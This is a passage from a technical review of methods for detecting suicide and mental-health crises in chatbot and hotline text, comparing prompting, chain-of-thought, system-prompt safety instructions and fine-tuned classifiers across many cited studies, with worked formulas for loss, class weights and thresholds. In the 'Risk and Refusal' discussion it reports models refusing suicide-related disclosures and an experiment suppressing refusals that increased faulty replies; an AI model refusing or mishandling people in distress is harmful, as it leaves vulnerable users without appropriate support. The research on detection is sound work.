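The examples made little difference to the two stronger models and helped the weakest one nearly catch up. For depression, they slightly raised GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores and lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.731 to 0.700.

Because the models gave only a 1 or a 0, each curve has a single measured point, and the area reduces to

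$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

GPT-4o's score of 0.731 therefore means that its sensitivity and specificity averaged 73%. The prompt may partly explain this modest result. It told the model to act as an experienced psychiatrist but never defined "high risk", and four examples can hardly convey a cut-off on a questionnaire that the model never saw.

Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, faced a harder problem because suicidal language is rare in what teenagers type on their phones. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 adolescents and found 749 (0.44%) that referred to suicide or self-harm in any way, including jokes. Prompts without examples (zero-shot) did not help GPT-4o mini distinguish such language well from general talk of depression or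 anxiety, so the team condensed its coding manual into a prompt with eight labelled examples. The team had tested the zero-shot prompts on only a few entries, so the study doesn't measure how much the examples helped.

With the examples, the model caught 86% of the suicide-related entries, but only 36% of its flags were correct, with roughly 1,150 false alarms for 640 correct flags. A list of words and phrases, including teenage slang, caught the same share, and 57% of its flags were correct. The list had an advantage, because the researchers had refined it on 12,000 other entries from the same project but gave the model eight examples.

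With a second prompt, GPT-4o mini classified whether each entry flagged by the list expressed the writer's own current and serious suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The prompt included three examples and up to 100 neighbouring entries for context. Recall was 65% and precision 34%, partly because the model confused slang used in exasperation with the same slang used in earnest. This distinction matters because staff judged that only about 14.5% of the suicide-related entries were sincere, current and about the writer's own active thoughts or behaviour. The filter still had some value, since in one group of adolescents, those with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour had 2.7 times the odds of producing entries that passed both steps, compared with 1.33 times for the word list alone.

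Examples made a larger difference in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had the open model Mixtral-8x7B rate 16 risk factors in each of 100 transcripts from a German crisis line for young people, 25 from each of four risk levels. The table gives sensitivity and specificity at a temperature (the model's randomness setting) of zero.

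| Experts' rating | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 0.88 |
| High | 0.05 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.70 | 0.23 / 0.80 |
| Very high | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.31 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.89 |

Without examples, the model almost never rated a transcript as high or very high risk, although half of the sample belonged in those categories. Much of the examples' effect was to correct this bias. For low risk, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.71 with and without examples, so the examples only replaced one kind of error with another. At the higher levels, the average rose by 0.08 to 0.10, but the confidence intervals overlap or touch.

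A few-shot sensitivity of 31% for the people at greatest risk is still far too low to rely on. The prompt may be only part of the reason. Mixtral is an old model, and it was given only the five passages that a search step selected from each transcript, so some of the evidence may have been left out.

The same study shows why consistency is a poor sign of accuracy. At temperature zero, the zero-shot prompt gave perfectly repeatable ratings for high and very high risk over 30 runs, because it missed nearly the same people every time.

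### Step-by-step reasoning

Researchers can also prompt the model to reason in writing before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. On the German transcripts, this worked about as well as including examples in the prompt for very high risk, but worse for high risk. The written reasoning sometimes contradicted itself. In one case the model wrote that the patient had confirmed a plan for suicide, then concluded that the patient had expressed no current suicidal ideation.

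The reasoning made this mistake visible, and a developer can add a rule that a plan always implies ideation. But the reasoning also made the ratings less stable when the model's outputs were more random. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, agreement between repeated low-risk ratings fell from 0.97 to 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). These results may not carry over to current reasoning models, which reason without being asked to.

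### Presenting the earlier conversation

The way a prompt presents earlier messages can matter as much as its instructions. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve scripts of five user messages each. Eight scripts escalated from vague distress to acute suicide risk, four openly and four through hints or contradictions. The other four described severe distress without suicidal thoughts. For each script that involved suicide risk, experts set the latest message by which a chatbot should have directed the user to suitable human help.

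The team ran the scripts on ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol), Gemini 3.5 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao in three formats:

- **Isolated:** the chatbot saw only the current message.
- **Reconstructed:** a fresh conversation contained all of the user's messages so far, in order, with an instruction to consider all of them.
- **Native:** the user's messages and the chatbot's replies alternated in one continuous conversation.

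| Outcome | Isolated | Reconstructed | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable help offered in time | 10 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Suicide risk explicitly recognised | 65.3% | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| Direct question about safety | 47.9% | 72.9% | 56.2% |
| Risk wrongly recognised in non-suicidal scripts | 11.7% | 21.7% | 18.3% |

The native conversations contained every message in the reconstructed prompts, but the chatbots offered timely help only slightly more often than they did for isolated messages. The delay was clearest early on. By the third message, the chatbots had offered suitable help in 11 of 24 reconstructed cases and one of 24 native ones.

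The experiment doesn't show which feature of the reconstructed prompt helped. The prompt gathered the evidence in one place, instructed the model to use it and left out the chatbot's earlier replies, which may have set a reassuring tone. False alarms also rose, so part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for flagging a crisis, although four control scripts are too few to be sure.

The averages hide large differences between models. Of the eight risk scripts, Doubao gave timely help in seven fewer with the native format than with the reconstructed one. Gemini did so in three fewer, but ChatGPT did so in one more. Some current models may not have this problem.

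A developer can still use the result without altering the chat, by sending a separate detector a list of the user's messages and an instruction to read them together. But without the chatbot's messages, the detector can miss the meaning of replies that depend on a previous question. In a real conversation, for example, a user may answer a direct question about suicide with just "yes". This study could not measure that problem because its scripts avoided such replies.

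### Safety instructions in deployed products

In a consumer chatbot, the system prompt is where the developer says how the model should handle distress. Anthropic's *System Prompts* makes Claude's instructions public. The version for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026, addresses several of the known gaps:

- After a purely factual question about suicide or self-harm, Claude should note that the topic is sensitive and offer to help find support.
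- If someone mentions distress and asks for information that could be used for self-harm, Claude should withhold it and address the distress.
- Claude should watch for mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops.
- If Claude suspects a crisis, it should express concern directly and offer resources, but avoid "safety assessment questions".

The last instruction conflicts with much of the research. The VERA-MH rubric gives a chatbot credit for confirming possible risk with a direct question, and Liu and colleagues scored such questions as good practice. A chatbot that followed Anthropic's instruction would lose marks on both. Developers and evaluators therefore need to agree on the desired behaviour before a score can show whether a prompt works.

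Anthropic revises the prompt's wording between models and sometimes after a model's release. The software developer Willison (2026) gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose original October 2025 prompt Anthropic updated in January 2026. Some instructions only keep facts current. The Opus 4.7 prompt, for example, directs users to a different eating disorder helpline because the previous one has closed.

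Other revisions compensate for a fault in the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt "largely dealt with" this problem and some areas of child safety that needed improvement, and Anthropic is working on correcting both in training for later models. The speed of a prompt change is an advantage here because people were going to use the model long before a retrained one was ready.

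However, the updates do not apply to the API, through which other companies build products on Claude. A mental health app that runs on Fable 5 therefore still has the fault, unless its developer writes similar instructions. Anthropic also runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies, so the published scores do not exactly describe what claude.ai users encounter.

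A system prompt also has to keep working as the conversation gets longer. Anthropic can add a reminder to the end of a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions in long conversations. This precaution suggests the original instructions lose influence over time, though it doesn't show how much.

### The same model with and without instructions

Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harm, but Transluce found that apps were not generally safer than APIs, apart from their crisis banners. Both findings can be true if a prompt corrects particular faults in a model that already behaves well in most conversations. An easy test will not show the prompt's effect. When Stamatis and colleagues gave GPT-5 plainly unsafe requests, it responded appropriately nearly 100% of the time with or without a safety prompt.

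Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Risk and Refusal*. They gave eight models social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and varied two additions to the prompt. One was a label describing the risk or themes in the post. The other was a protocol, written with clinicians, that explained how to acknowledge the disclosure, check immediate safety and connect the person with support. An automated judge checked each reply for 29 possible faults.

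The protocol alone significantly reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). The label alone did not reliably help. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, it made four of the eight models worse and none significantly better. GPT-4o mini's share of faulty replies rose from 39.4% to 56.7%. With both the protocol and the label, each model's share of faulty replies to these posts was between 1.9% and 3.3%.

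This is close to a direct test of whether better detection would be enough, because the label gave the model the information a detector would have provided. Models given the label refused less often, but some then recommended irrelevant resources or escalated the situation needlessly. Suppressing refusals inside the model did not solve the problem either. On a set of Reddit posts that drew many refusals, this intervention cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from 34.0% to 0.3%, but its faulty replies rose from 48.2% to 71.9%.

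The real improvement is probably smaller than the results suggest. The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the scoring rubric, so a reply that followed the protocol was likely to score well. Every post also concerned suicide or self-harm, so the study cannot show whether the protocol would make a chatbot overreact to harmless messages.

Instructions can also make a model less safe. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) compared a baseline system prompt with a moderately supportive one and a strongly validating one. The moderate prompt did not change safety scores significantly, but the strongly validating one lowered them. Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen showed large drops, while Claude and MiniMax stayed fairly safe. A company that instructs its chatbot to be warmer could weaken its crisis handling without changing the safety instructions. The effect would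 depend on the model, so each change to the wording or the model calls for a new test.

### Letting software choose the wording

Developers can automate the search for a good prompt. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025), a study of academic citations, writes the aim as a formula:

$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; S(P, D_{val})$$

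Prompt-optimisation software tries prompts $P$ from a set $\mathcal{P}$ and keeps the one with the highest score $S$ on a set of labelled validation examples $D_{val}$. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes two such methods in DSPy, an open-source tool. MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples, using a statistical model to predict which combinations are worth trying. GEPA uses a language model to analyse earlier results and rewrite the instructions over successive rounds.

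*Asking the Right Questions* (2025) used DSPy for a clinical task, writing templates for specialist consultations. An automated grader penalised missing elements and excess length, and DSPy revised the prompt until the scores stopped improving. None of these three studies optimised a prompt for crisis detection, but the procedure would be the same.

The choice of $S$ would matter a great deal. If 0.05% of messages involve a crisis, a prompt that never flags anything is 99.95% accurate, so software that maximises accuracy could well select it. A developer can instead set a penalty for each missed crisis and each false alarm and have the software minimise the total penalty.

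Any search for a prompt, by software or by hand, tends to overstate how well the chosen prompt works. Suppose a developer compares 20 prompts on 50 crisis messages, and each prompt would catch 90% of such messages on average. If their errors are independent, there is about a 91% chance that at least one prompt catches 48 or more of the 50. The developer would then report a sensitivity of at least 96% for a prompt that is no better than the rest. Testing the chosen prompt once on held-out messages would expose the overestimate, but if the developer checks those messages after every edit, they become another validation set.

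## Fine-tuning a detector, and how it compares with prompting

When prompting, a developer has to convey a standard of judgement in a few definitions and examples, while fine-tuning lets them use hundreds or thousands of labelled cases. But somebody has to collect and label those cases, and the detector will reproduce any systematic mistakes in the labels.

### How fine-tuning works

The developer starts with labelled texts, for example 1 for a crisis and 0 for no crisis, and divides them into a training set, a validation set and a held-out test set. The base model may be an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, a fairly small model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The developer then adds a layer that converts those numbers into a probability. The base model may also be a decoder, the type of model behind chatbots, which learns to write the correct label. Training repeats four steps:

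1. The model reads a batch of training texts and gives each one a probability of being a crisis.
2. A formula called the loss measures how wrong those probabilities are.
3. Software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. After each full pass through the training set, called an epoch, the developer measures the loss on the validation set.

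The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts in the batch, $y_i$ is the label of text $i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ is the model's probability that it is a crisis. If the model gives a true crisis a probability of 0.9, the loss for that text is 0.11. At 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so a confident mistake adds much more to the loss than an uncertain one.

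The update in step 3 is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each text pushes the model's score up or down in proportion to $\hat{p}_i - y_i$. A crisis that the model puts at 0.1 therefore pushes nine times as hard as one it already puts at 0.9.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power. Byun and colleagues, who fine-tuned three models for CRADLE Bench, did this only for the smallest, which has 14 billion weights. For the two larger models they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them. Correcting each weight in an 8,192 by 8,192 table separately would require training 67 million numbers. LoRA instead builds the correction from two thin tables, which together contain about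 131,000 numbers at rank 8, the setting used for one of these models.

Developers use the validation set to decide when to stop training. Training loss usually keeps falling, but at some point the model starts to memorise its examples, and the loss on texts outside the training set rises. Developers therefore keep the version with the lowest validation loss. In five of the six CRADLE Bench runs, that was the version after the third epoch, and in the other it was the version after the second. Because the validation set was used to choose the version, only the held-out test gives a fair score, as with a choice between prompts.

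### Class weights for rare cases

Plain cross-entropy loss can be low even for a useless detector when crises are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 training messages are crises. A model that gives every message a probability of 0.5% has an average loss of only about 0.03, although it cannot tell crises from other messages. The crises affect training very little because they are so few.

A common remedy is to multiply the loss on each crisis by a class weight $w$:

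$$L_w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,w\,y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\,\big]$$

With $w = 20$, one missed crisis changes the model's parameters as much as 20 would without weighting. Showing the model each rare example several times has a similar effect. Neither method adds information, so if the training set contains only 15 examples of attempted suicide, a high weight may just make the model memorise them.

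Weighting also changes what the output means. If the true probability of a crisis is $p$, a model trained with weight $w$ minimises its loss by giving

$$q = \frac{w\,p}{w\,p + (1-p)}$$

When $w = 20$, the detector outputs 50% for a message whose true probability is 4.8%. The developer has to account for this when setting the threshold for a flag.

### Deriving the threshold

Let $C_{fn}$ be the cost of missing a crisis and $C_{fp}$ the cost of a false alarm. If a message has probability $p$ of being a crisis, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$, and leaving it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{fn}$. Flagging is the better choice when

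$$(1-p)\,C_{fp} < p\,C_{fn} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag everything with an estimated crisis probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Many classifiers use a threshold of 50% by default, which is correct only if the two errors are equally bad.

The ratio depends on what happens when a message is flagged. With a ratio of 20, the example detector in the first section would be worse than no detector. In a million messages, its 470 correct flags would prevent as much harm as 9,400 false alarms cause, but it would raise 9,995. That conclusion might be reasonable if each flag goes to a human reviewer. If a flag displays a banner with a helpline number, a developer could defend a ratio of 1,000, which puts the threshold at 0.1%. No dataset can supply this ratio, because it is a judgement about how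 much harm each error does.

The rule also needs probabilities that are accurate for live traffic. Among messages that the detector puts at 5%, about 5% should turn out to be crises. Two common practices make the outputs too high:

- **Class weights.** A weight of 20 with a threshold of 50% flags the same messages, in theory, as no weight with a threshold of 4.8%. A developer who uses both the weight and the lower threshold counts the cost of a miss twice, and the detector will flag anyone whose true probability is above 0.25%.
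- **Balanced training data.** If half of the training messages are crises but only 0.05% of live messages are, the odds in the output are about 2,000 times too high. The threshold of 4.8% then corresponds to an output of 99.0%. This conversion assumes that live crises and live harmless messages resemble those in the training set.

*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* describes a classifier that identifies higher-risk clients from their chats with counsellors on SafeUT, a crisis service. Its AUROC was 0.90, so it usually ranked higher-risk clients above lower-risk ones. But at the threshold the researchers used, it missed 38% of the higher-risk encounters and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, that threshold was too high, and the developers could lower it without retraining the classifier.

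### Labels from a vote of models

Clinicians' time is expensive, so Byun and colleagues had clinicians label only the 600 test posts and 420 development posts in CRADLE Bench and used models to label the training set. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled the same 4,287 Reddit posts. All three gave identical labels to 3,058 posts, and two agreed on another 1,123. The team discarded the 106 posts on which all three disagreed.

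This produced two training sets, one with the 4,181 posts that had a majority label and one with only the 3,058 unanimous posts. The team fine-tuned three open models on each. The table shows the percentage of test posts for which a model gave exactly the right set of labels, including whether each crisis was ongoing or past.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Majority labels | Unanimous labels |
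|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

Fine-tuning helped in all six cases, by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. Byun and colleagues suggest that small models benefit from cleaner labels and large ones from more data, but call this observation preliminary. On 600 posts, the two versions of Qwen3-14B differ by ten posts, the two versions of Llama by two, and the two versions of Qwen2.5-72B not at all.

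Keeping only posts with unanimous labels makes the training data cleaner, but it removes many of the difficult and unusual crises that are most important for training a crisis detector. Posts with more than one label fell from 435 to 186, and labels for ongoing child abuse fell from 39 to 15, while the share of "no crisis" labels rose from 25% to 31%.

That may partly explain why average recall across the 15 labels fell by roughly three to five points for both larger models, despite the headline gains and whichever training set the team used. Byun and colleagues attribute the fall to more cautious models and too few examples of rare categories. It may be smaller than it looks, because each label counts equally in the average. Only four test posts involve past passive ideation, so missing one more of them lowers the average by 1.7 points. Still, a developer who looked only at the share of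 exact matches would choose a model that may miss more crises.

The fine-tuned models also did worse than the models that supplied their training labels. With a long prompt containing definitions and examples, GPT-5 labelled 81.8% of the test posts exactly right, Claude 82.2%, and a majority vote of the three models 84.5%, compared with 77.8% for the best fine-tuned model. The comparison slightly favours GPT-5 and Claude, because an expert rechecked the human labels that differed from their output. But the gap is large enough that a developer who can afford to run a frontier model on every message would have done better with a prompt.

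A model fine-tuned on majority-vote labels cannot learn a rule that the voting models get wrong. The clinicians counted an incident as child abuse only if the perpetrator was an adult, but prompted models often applied the label to incidents between children too. When the majority vote labelled a test post as past child abuse, it was right only 57% of the time. The same three models labelled the training set in the same way, so the fine-tuned models probably learned this mistake from their examples. Correcting it would require a few hundred posts that clinicians had labelled.

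### A direct comparison on hotline calls

The most direct comparison of the two approaches uses labels that trained people recorded during their ordinary work. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection* (Deng, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PsyCrisisBench, a test of 540 calls to a psychological support hotline in Hangzhou, China. Half of the calls were high-risk, and the team matched the others to them by time of call, gender, marital status and type of call. The calls lasted 33 minutes on average, and speech-recognition software transcribed them.

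After each call, the operator completed a standard questionnaire, from which the team derived four yes-or-no labels: depression, suicidal ideation, a suicide plan and high risk. A caller with suicidal ideation counted as high-risk if they also had a plan or scored enough points for other risk factors, such as an earlier attempt.

The team tested 64 models without examples. They also tested the 38 models that could take long enough inputs by giving them four complete example calls, two high-risk and two not. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, using 520 calls to the same hotline from the previous year, four-fifths for training and one-fifth for validation. Training ran for three epochs in batches of 16, which is only about 78 weight updates.

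The table gives F1 scores. The last column is the score of a detector that answers yes to every call, calculated from the number of calls with each label.

| Label | Best prompt, no examples | Best prompt, four examples | 1.5B model before | 1.5B model after | Human operators | Yes to every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.654 | 0.709 | 0.607 | 0.805 | 0.729 | 0.603 |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.893 | 0.910 | 0.722 |
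| Suicide plan | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.620 | 0.753 | 0.772 | 0.533 |
| High risk | 0.896 | 0.907 | 0.720 | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.667 |

Before fine-tuning, the small model was hardly better at detecting depression than a detector that labels everyone as depressed. Afterwards it beat every prompted model on depression and ideation, including some that are probably hundreds of times larger, and came close on the other two labels. Only the advantage on depression is clear, because the confidence intervals for ideation overlap. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the answer format rather than from judging risk better, since the test counted any answer in the wrong format as an error.

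Detection of depression probably improved most because the hotline had its own definition. Deng and colleagues point out that general models may use the everyday meaning of the word, while the hotline's label followed stricter psychiatric criteria. Four examples can convey only part of those criteria, but more than 400 training calls show how they apply to many different callers. Suicidal ideation has a more widely shared meaning, so prompted models already detected it well.

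Adding examples to the prompt helped most models with depression and ideation, but it significantly improved only 19 of the 38 models on high risk and eight on plans. The best F1 for high risk rose only from 0.896 to 0.907, and different models achieved those two scores. QwQ-32B, which scored highest with examples, improved more, from 0.874 to 0.907.

The choice of examples also mattered. In a separate experiment, the team gave Qwen2.5-7B between two and eight randomly chosen calls as examples and repeated each condition ten times. Four random examples raised its F1 for high risk from 0.763 to 0.819. But its F1 for plans fell as the number of examples grew, from 0.751 with none to 0.721 with eight. Deng and colleagues suggest that unsuitable examples added noise. A developer with only a few labelled cases should therefore test several sets of them before choosing which to use in a prompt.

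### How far to trust the hotline results

The human scores come from two trained operators who each read 270 transcripts without hearing the recordings. The task was unfamiliar to them, and the transcripts were full of errors. Only one operator rated each call, so the study could not measure how well two operators would agree. The scores are a fair standard for judging a written transcript, but they provide little evidence of whether a model could match an operator during a live call.

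Crises may also be easier to detect in these transcripts than in chatbot conversations. Operators work through the questionnaire's topics as they talk, so many transcripts contain a direct question about suicide and the caller's answer. A detector could also learn to recognise how operators talk once they realise that a caller is in danger. Chatbot users often volunteer much less, and the chatbot may never ask them about suicide.

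The training and test calls all came from one hotline, with the same questionnaire and transcription system. This is a fair test for that hotline, and training on the earlier year and testing on the later one makes it stronger. But it does not show that the detector would work for another service or in another language.

High-risk calls were also far more common in the test than among real callers. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* (Rao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts the real share at about 1.5%. If the fine-tuned model's sensitivity and specificity were both 88.6%, which would match its F1 score for high risk, its precision with that share of high-risk calls would be about 11%, or roughly eight false alarms for each correct flag.

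### A second study of the same hotline

Rao and colleagues used 1,057 calls from the same hotline and the same two years, so their results are not independent evidence. However, they trained their detector differently. They used an OpenAI model to convert each transcript into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. They left that model unchanged and trained a small network to predict all four labels from the embedding. The loss was the sum of the cross-entropies for the four labels, plus a term that penalized errors in reconstructing the embedding.

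The trained network did not beat prompting. It correctly classified 80.3% of the later year's calls as high-risk or not, compared with 82.7% for GPT-4o with a few examples. Three prompted models were also significantly better than the network at identifying suicide plans. Rao and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 50 calls, which raised its F1 score for mood to 74.3%, about the same as the trained network's 73.2%. Fifty calls may therefore be enough to teach a model a local definition of a common condition, but they would include too few examples of rare conditions to teach those.

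The scores for high risk are lower than in PsyCrisisBench, where several prompted models exceeded an F1 of 0.85. Rao and colleagues used only the caller's words, while Deng and colleagues included the operator's. That difference may explain part of the gap, which would support the suspicion that operators' questions make the task easier. But the two teams also used different transcription software and prompts, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

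The trained network does have one practical advantage over the prompted models, which returned only yes or no. It outputs a probability, so a hotline can move the threshold as its staffing changes. Developers can sometimes get a probability from a chat model by reading how likely it was to write each answer, but some providers don't allow this.

Rao and colleagues also simulated the real rate of high-risk calls, using four high-risk calls for every 270 others. The network still found 79% of the high-risk calls, with an overall accuracy of 79%. These figures imply a precision of only about 5%, or about 18 false alarms for every correct flag. Rao and colleagues describe the network as an effective tool for setting priorities. It could help to order a queue of callers who will all speak to someone, but a busy hotline could not interrupt its staff for every flag.

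Trained operators' records in the same data also contain errors. By the hotline's definition, every high-risk caller has suicidal thoughts, yet operators recorded that the caller had none in 26 of the 526 high-risk calls. A detector trained on such records learns from contradictory examples, and even a perfect detector would appear to make mistakes when tested against them.

### Large gains on group chats

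In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains from fine-tuning. They collected messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide, searched them for signal words, including slang and euphemisms, and gathered the messages around each one. This produced 13,312 segments in six categories: no risk, depressed mood, suicidal ideation, discussion of methods, attempts, and encouraging or abusing someone else.

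These are the F1 scores, averaged over the six categories, for seven models with a prompt that contained no examples:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM4-Z1-9B | 58.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2 | 86.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.3 | 82.7 |
| Phi-4 | 59.0 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 79.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 58.1 | 62.6 |

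Six of the seven fine-tuned models beat all of the more than 40 models that the team prompted, the best of which scored 77.3 with three examples per category. Newer and generally more capable models did not close the gap. With examples, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.1 and the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 68.2. This suggests that the hard part is learning the study's six categories and the groups' slang, which models do not pick up just by becoming more capable in general.

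The source of the labels makes the result less impressive. Psychology students annotated segments, but Wang and colleagues say the training data for their experiments came from a machine-labelled set. Seventeen open models voted on 11,189 segments, and the team kept the 7,148 on which at least two-thirds of the votes agreed, excluding the other 36.1% from both training and evaluation. Removing the ambiguous cases makes the test easier, and a model trained on the vote will do well if the vote also determines the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the voters, which may be why it scored higher than its successor.

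Fine-tuning did not make up for missing context. When the fine-tuned models saw only the user's suspicious message and not the surrounding conversation, their scores fell by about three to nine points compared with the full prompt. They did better when the team masked the signal words but kept the conversation. Gemma-2-9B, for example, scored 85.1 without the signal words and 74.4 without the context. A detector fine-tuned on isolated messages will probably still miss risk that builds over several turns.

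### When the model misses the gravest cases

An average over categories can hide a complete failure in one of them. *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) compared two fine-tuned encoders, based on BERT and RoBERTa, with six prompted language models. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 conversations from social media posts, and psychology experts labelled the conversations by type of concern and level of risk. The encoders were trained on 700 of these conversations, while the prompted models received five examples.

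| Share of cases found | BERT | RoBERTa | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 86.8% | 89.5% | at most 73.7% |
| Suicide attempts | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Moderate risk | 82.6% | 91.3% | 21.7% to 56.5% |
| Severe risk | 0% | 0% | 75% to 100% |

The encoders also had much higher overall accuracy. RoBERTa identified the type of concern correctly in 76.7% of the test conversations, compared with at most 45.3% for the prompted models. A developer who chose by accuracy would have picked RoBERTa, which found none of the attempts or severe cases.

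This failure is unsurprising given the training data. Only 23 of the 1,000 conversations involved an attempt, so the encoders trained on about 16 such conversations, compared with roughly 170 that involved ideation. This kind of classifier outputs the most probable label, and ideation was about ten times as common, so a conversation had to look more than ten times as typical of an attempt as of ideation to be labelled an attempt. Class weights or a separate threshold for attempts might have partly corrected this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report using either.

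The test set was too small to measure how well any of the models detected attempts. It had 150 conversations and, judging from the reported percentages, only four attempts. A model that found none of the four could still have a true sensitivity of up to 60%, so scores of 0% and 50% are not reliably different. The evidence of a difference between models is stronger for severe cases. There appear to have been eight, and the encoders found none of them, while four of the prompted models found all eight.

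Despite their 0% recall on attempts, the encoders may still have labelled these people as at risk, by classing attempts as ideation and severe cases as moderate. That would fit the study's finding that RoBERTa put conversations in the right order of severity more consistently than any other model. If so, a system that responded to every label of moderate or above would still have flagged many of these people but underestimated how urgently they needed help.

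The fine-tuned models were also much smaller and older in design than the prompted ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the model. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) helps to separate them by fine-tuning both kinds of model on helpline calls. A 70-billion-parameter Arabic decoder detected none of the high-risk calls without examples and 66.7% after fine-tuning. Its recall for the wider group of callers at risk rose from 12.8% to 74.4%, and an English model's rose from 38.5% to 76.9%. The best encoder did worse than the best decoder in both languages and for both levels of risk.

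Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to find the most serious cases. The failure in MHDash was probably due to too few examples, the type of model, or both. The Arabic study is also small: its percentages are consistent with about 39 at-risk calls and 18 high-risk ones. High-risk calls were also far more common in its test set than they would be on most services.

### Deciding whether to fine-tune

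Training a model on general mental health material does not replace training it on the detection task itself. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) describes a study that tested 127 open models on three tasks, including detecting suicidal ideation. Versions tuned for mental health, medicine or safety showed no reliable gain over their base models. The gains on the Hangzhou and Telegram data came from labelled examples of the exact decision the detector had to make. A model whose description mentions mental health may therefore not be a good crisis detector.

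Fine-tuning is most likely to be worthwhile when a service has its own definitions and expects to keep them, as does a hotline with a fixed questionnaire and years of labelled calls. The hotline may also be unable to send transcripts to an outside company, but it can run a model with 1.5 billion weights on its own computers. The low running cost also matters for chatbots, because a detector may have to read every message.

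A prompt is the better starting point for a developer who is still working out the categories. In the first three rounds of annotation for CRADLE Bench, the clinicians added a category for child abuse, separated ongoing from past crises and divided suicidal ideation into active and passive. Each change takes a few lines in a prompt, but a fine-tuned detector would need new labels and another round of training. The same applies when users adopt new slang or the law changes what a service must report.

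The number of rare cases matters more than the total number of examples. About 400 calls were enough in Hangzhou because the team selected them so that half were high-risk. At a rate of 1.5%, a random sample of 400 calls would have contained about six high-risk ones. No study here establishes a minimum, but the roughly 16 attempts in MHDash were clearly too few for its encoders. A developer can search old records for more rare cases, ask clinicians to write some, or generate them with a language model, as the next section describes.

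A detector can also fail when the people or the setting change. None of these studies trained a detector on one service and tested it on another, or on real chatbot traffic. Rao and colleagues did use an American set of interviews, but only to test a separate classifier for depression instead of suicide risk. Someone who fine-tunes a detector on forum posts and deploys it in a chatbot therefore has little evidence about how it will perform. Ready-made commercial safety filters, covered in a later section, raise the same problem because their vendors chose the data and the definitions.

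The prompted models in these comparisons are also getting old. PsyCrisisBench tested none released after the first half of 2025, and a current frontier model might do better than the fine-tuned one on ideation. Before paying for training labels, a developer can write a careful prompt, run it on the best available model and measure its errors on a few hundred cases labelled by clinicians. The developer needs those cases anyway, to set the threshold and to test whichever detector they deploy.

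## Synthetic conversations and curriculum training

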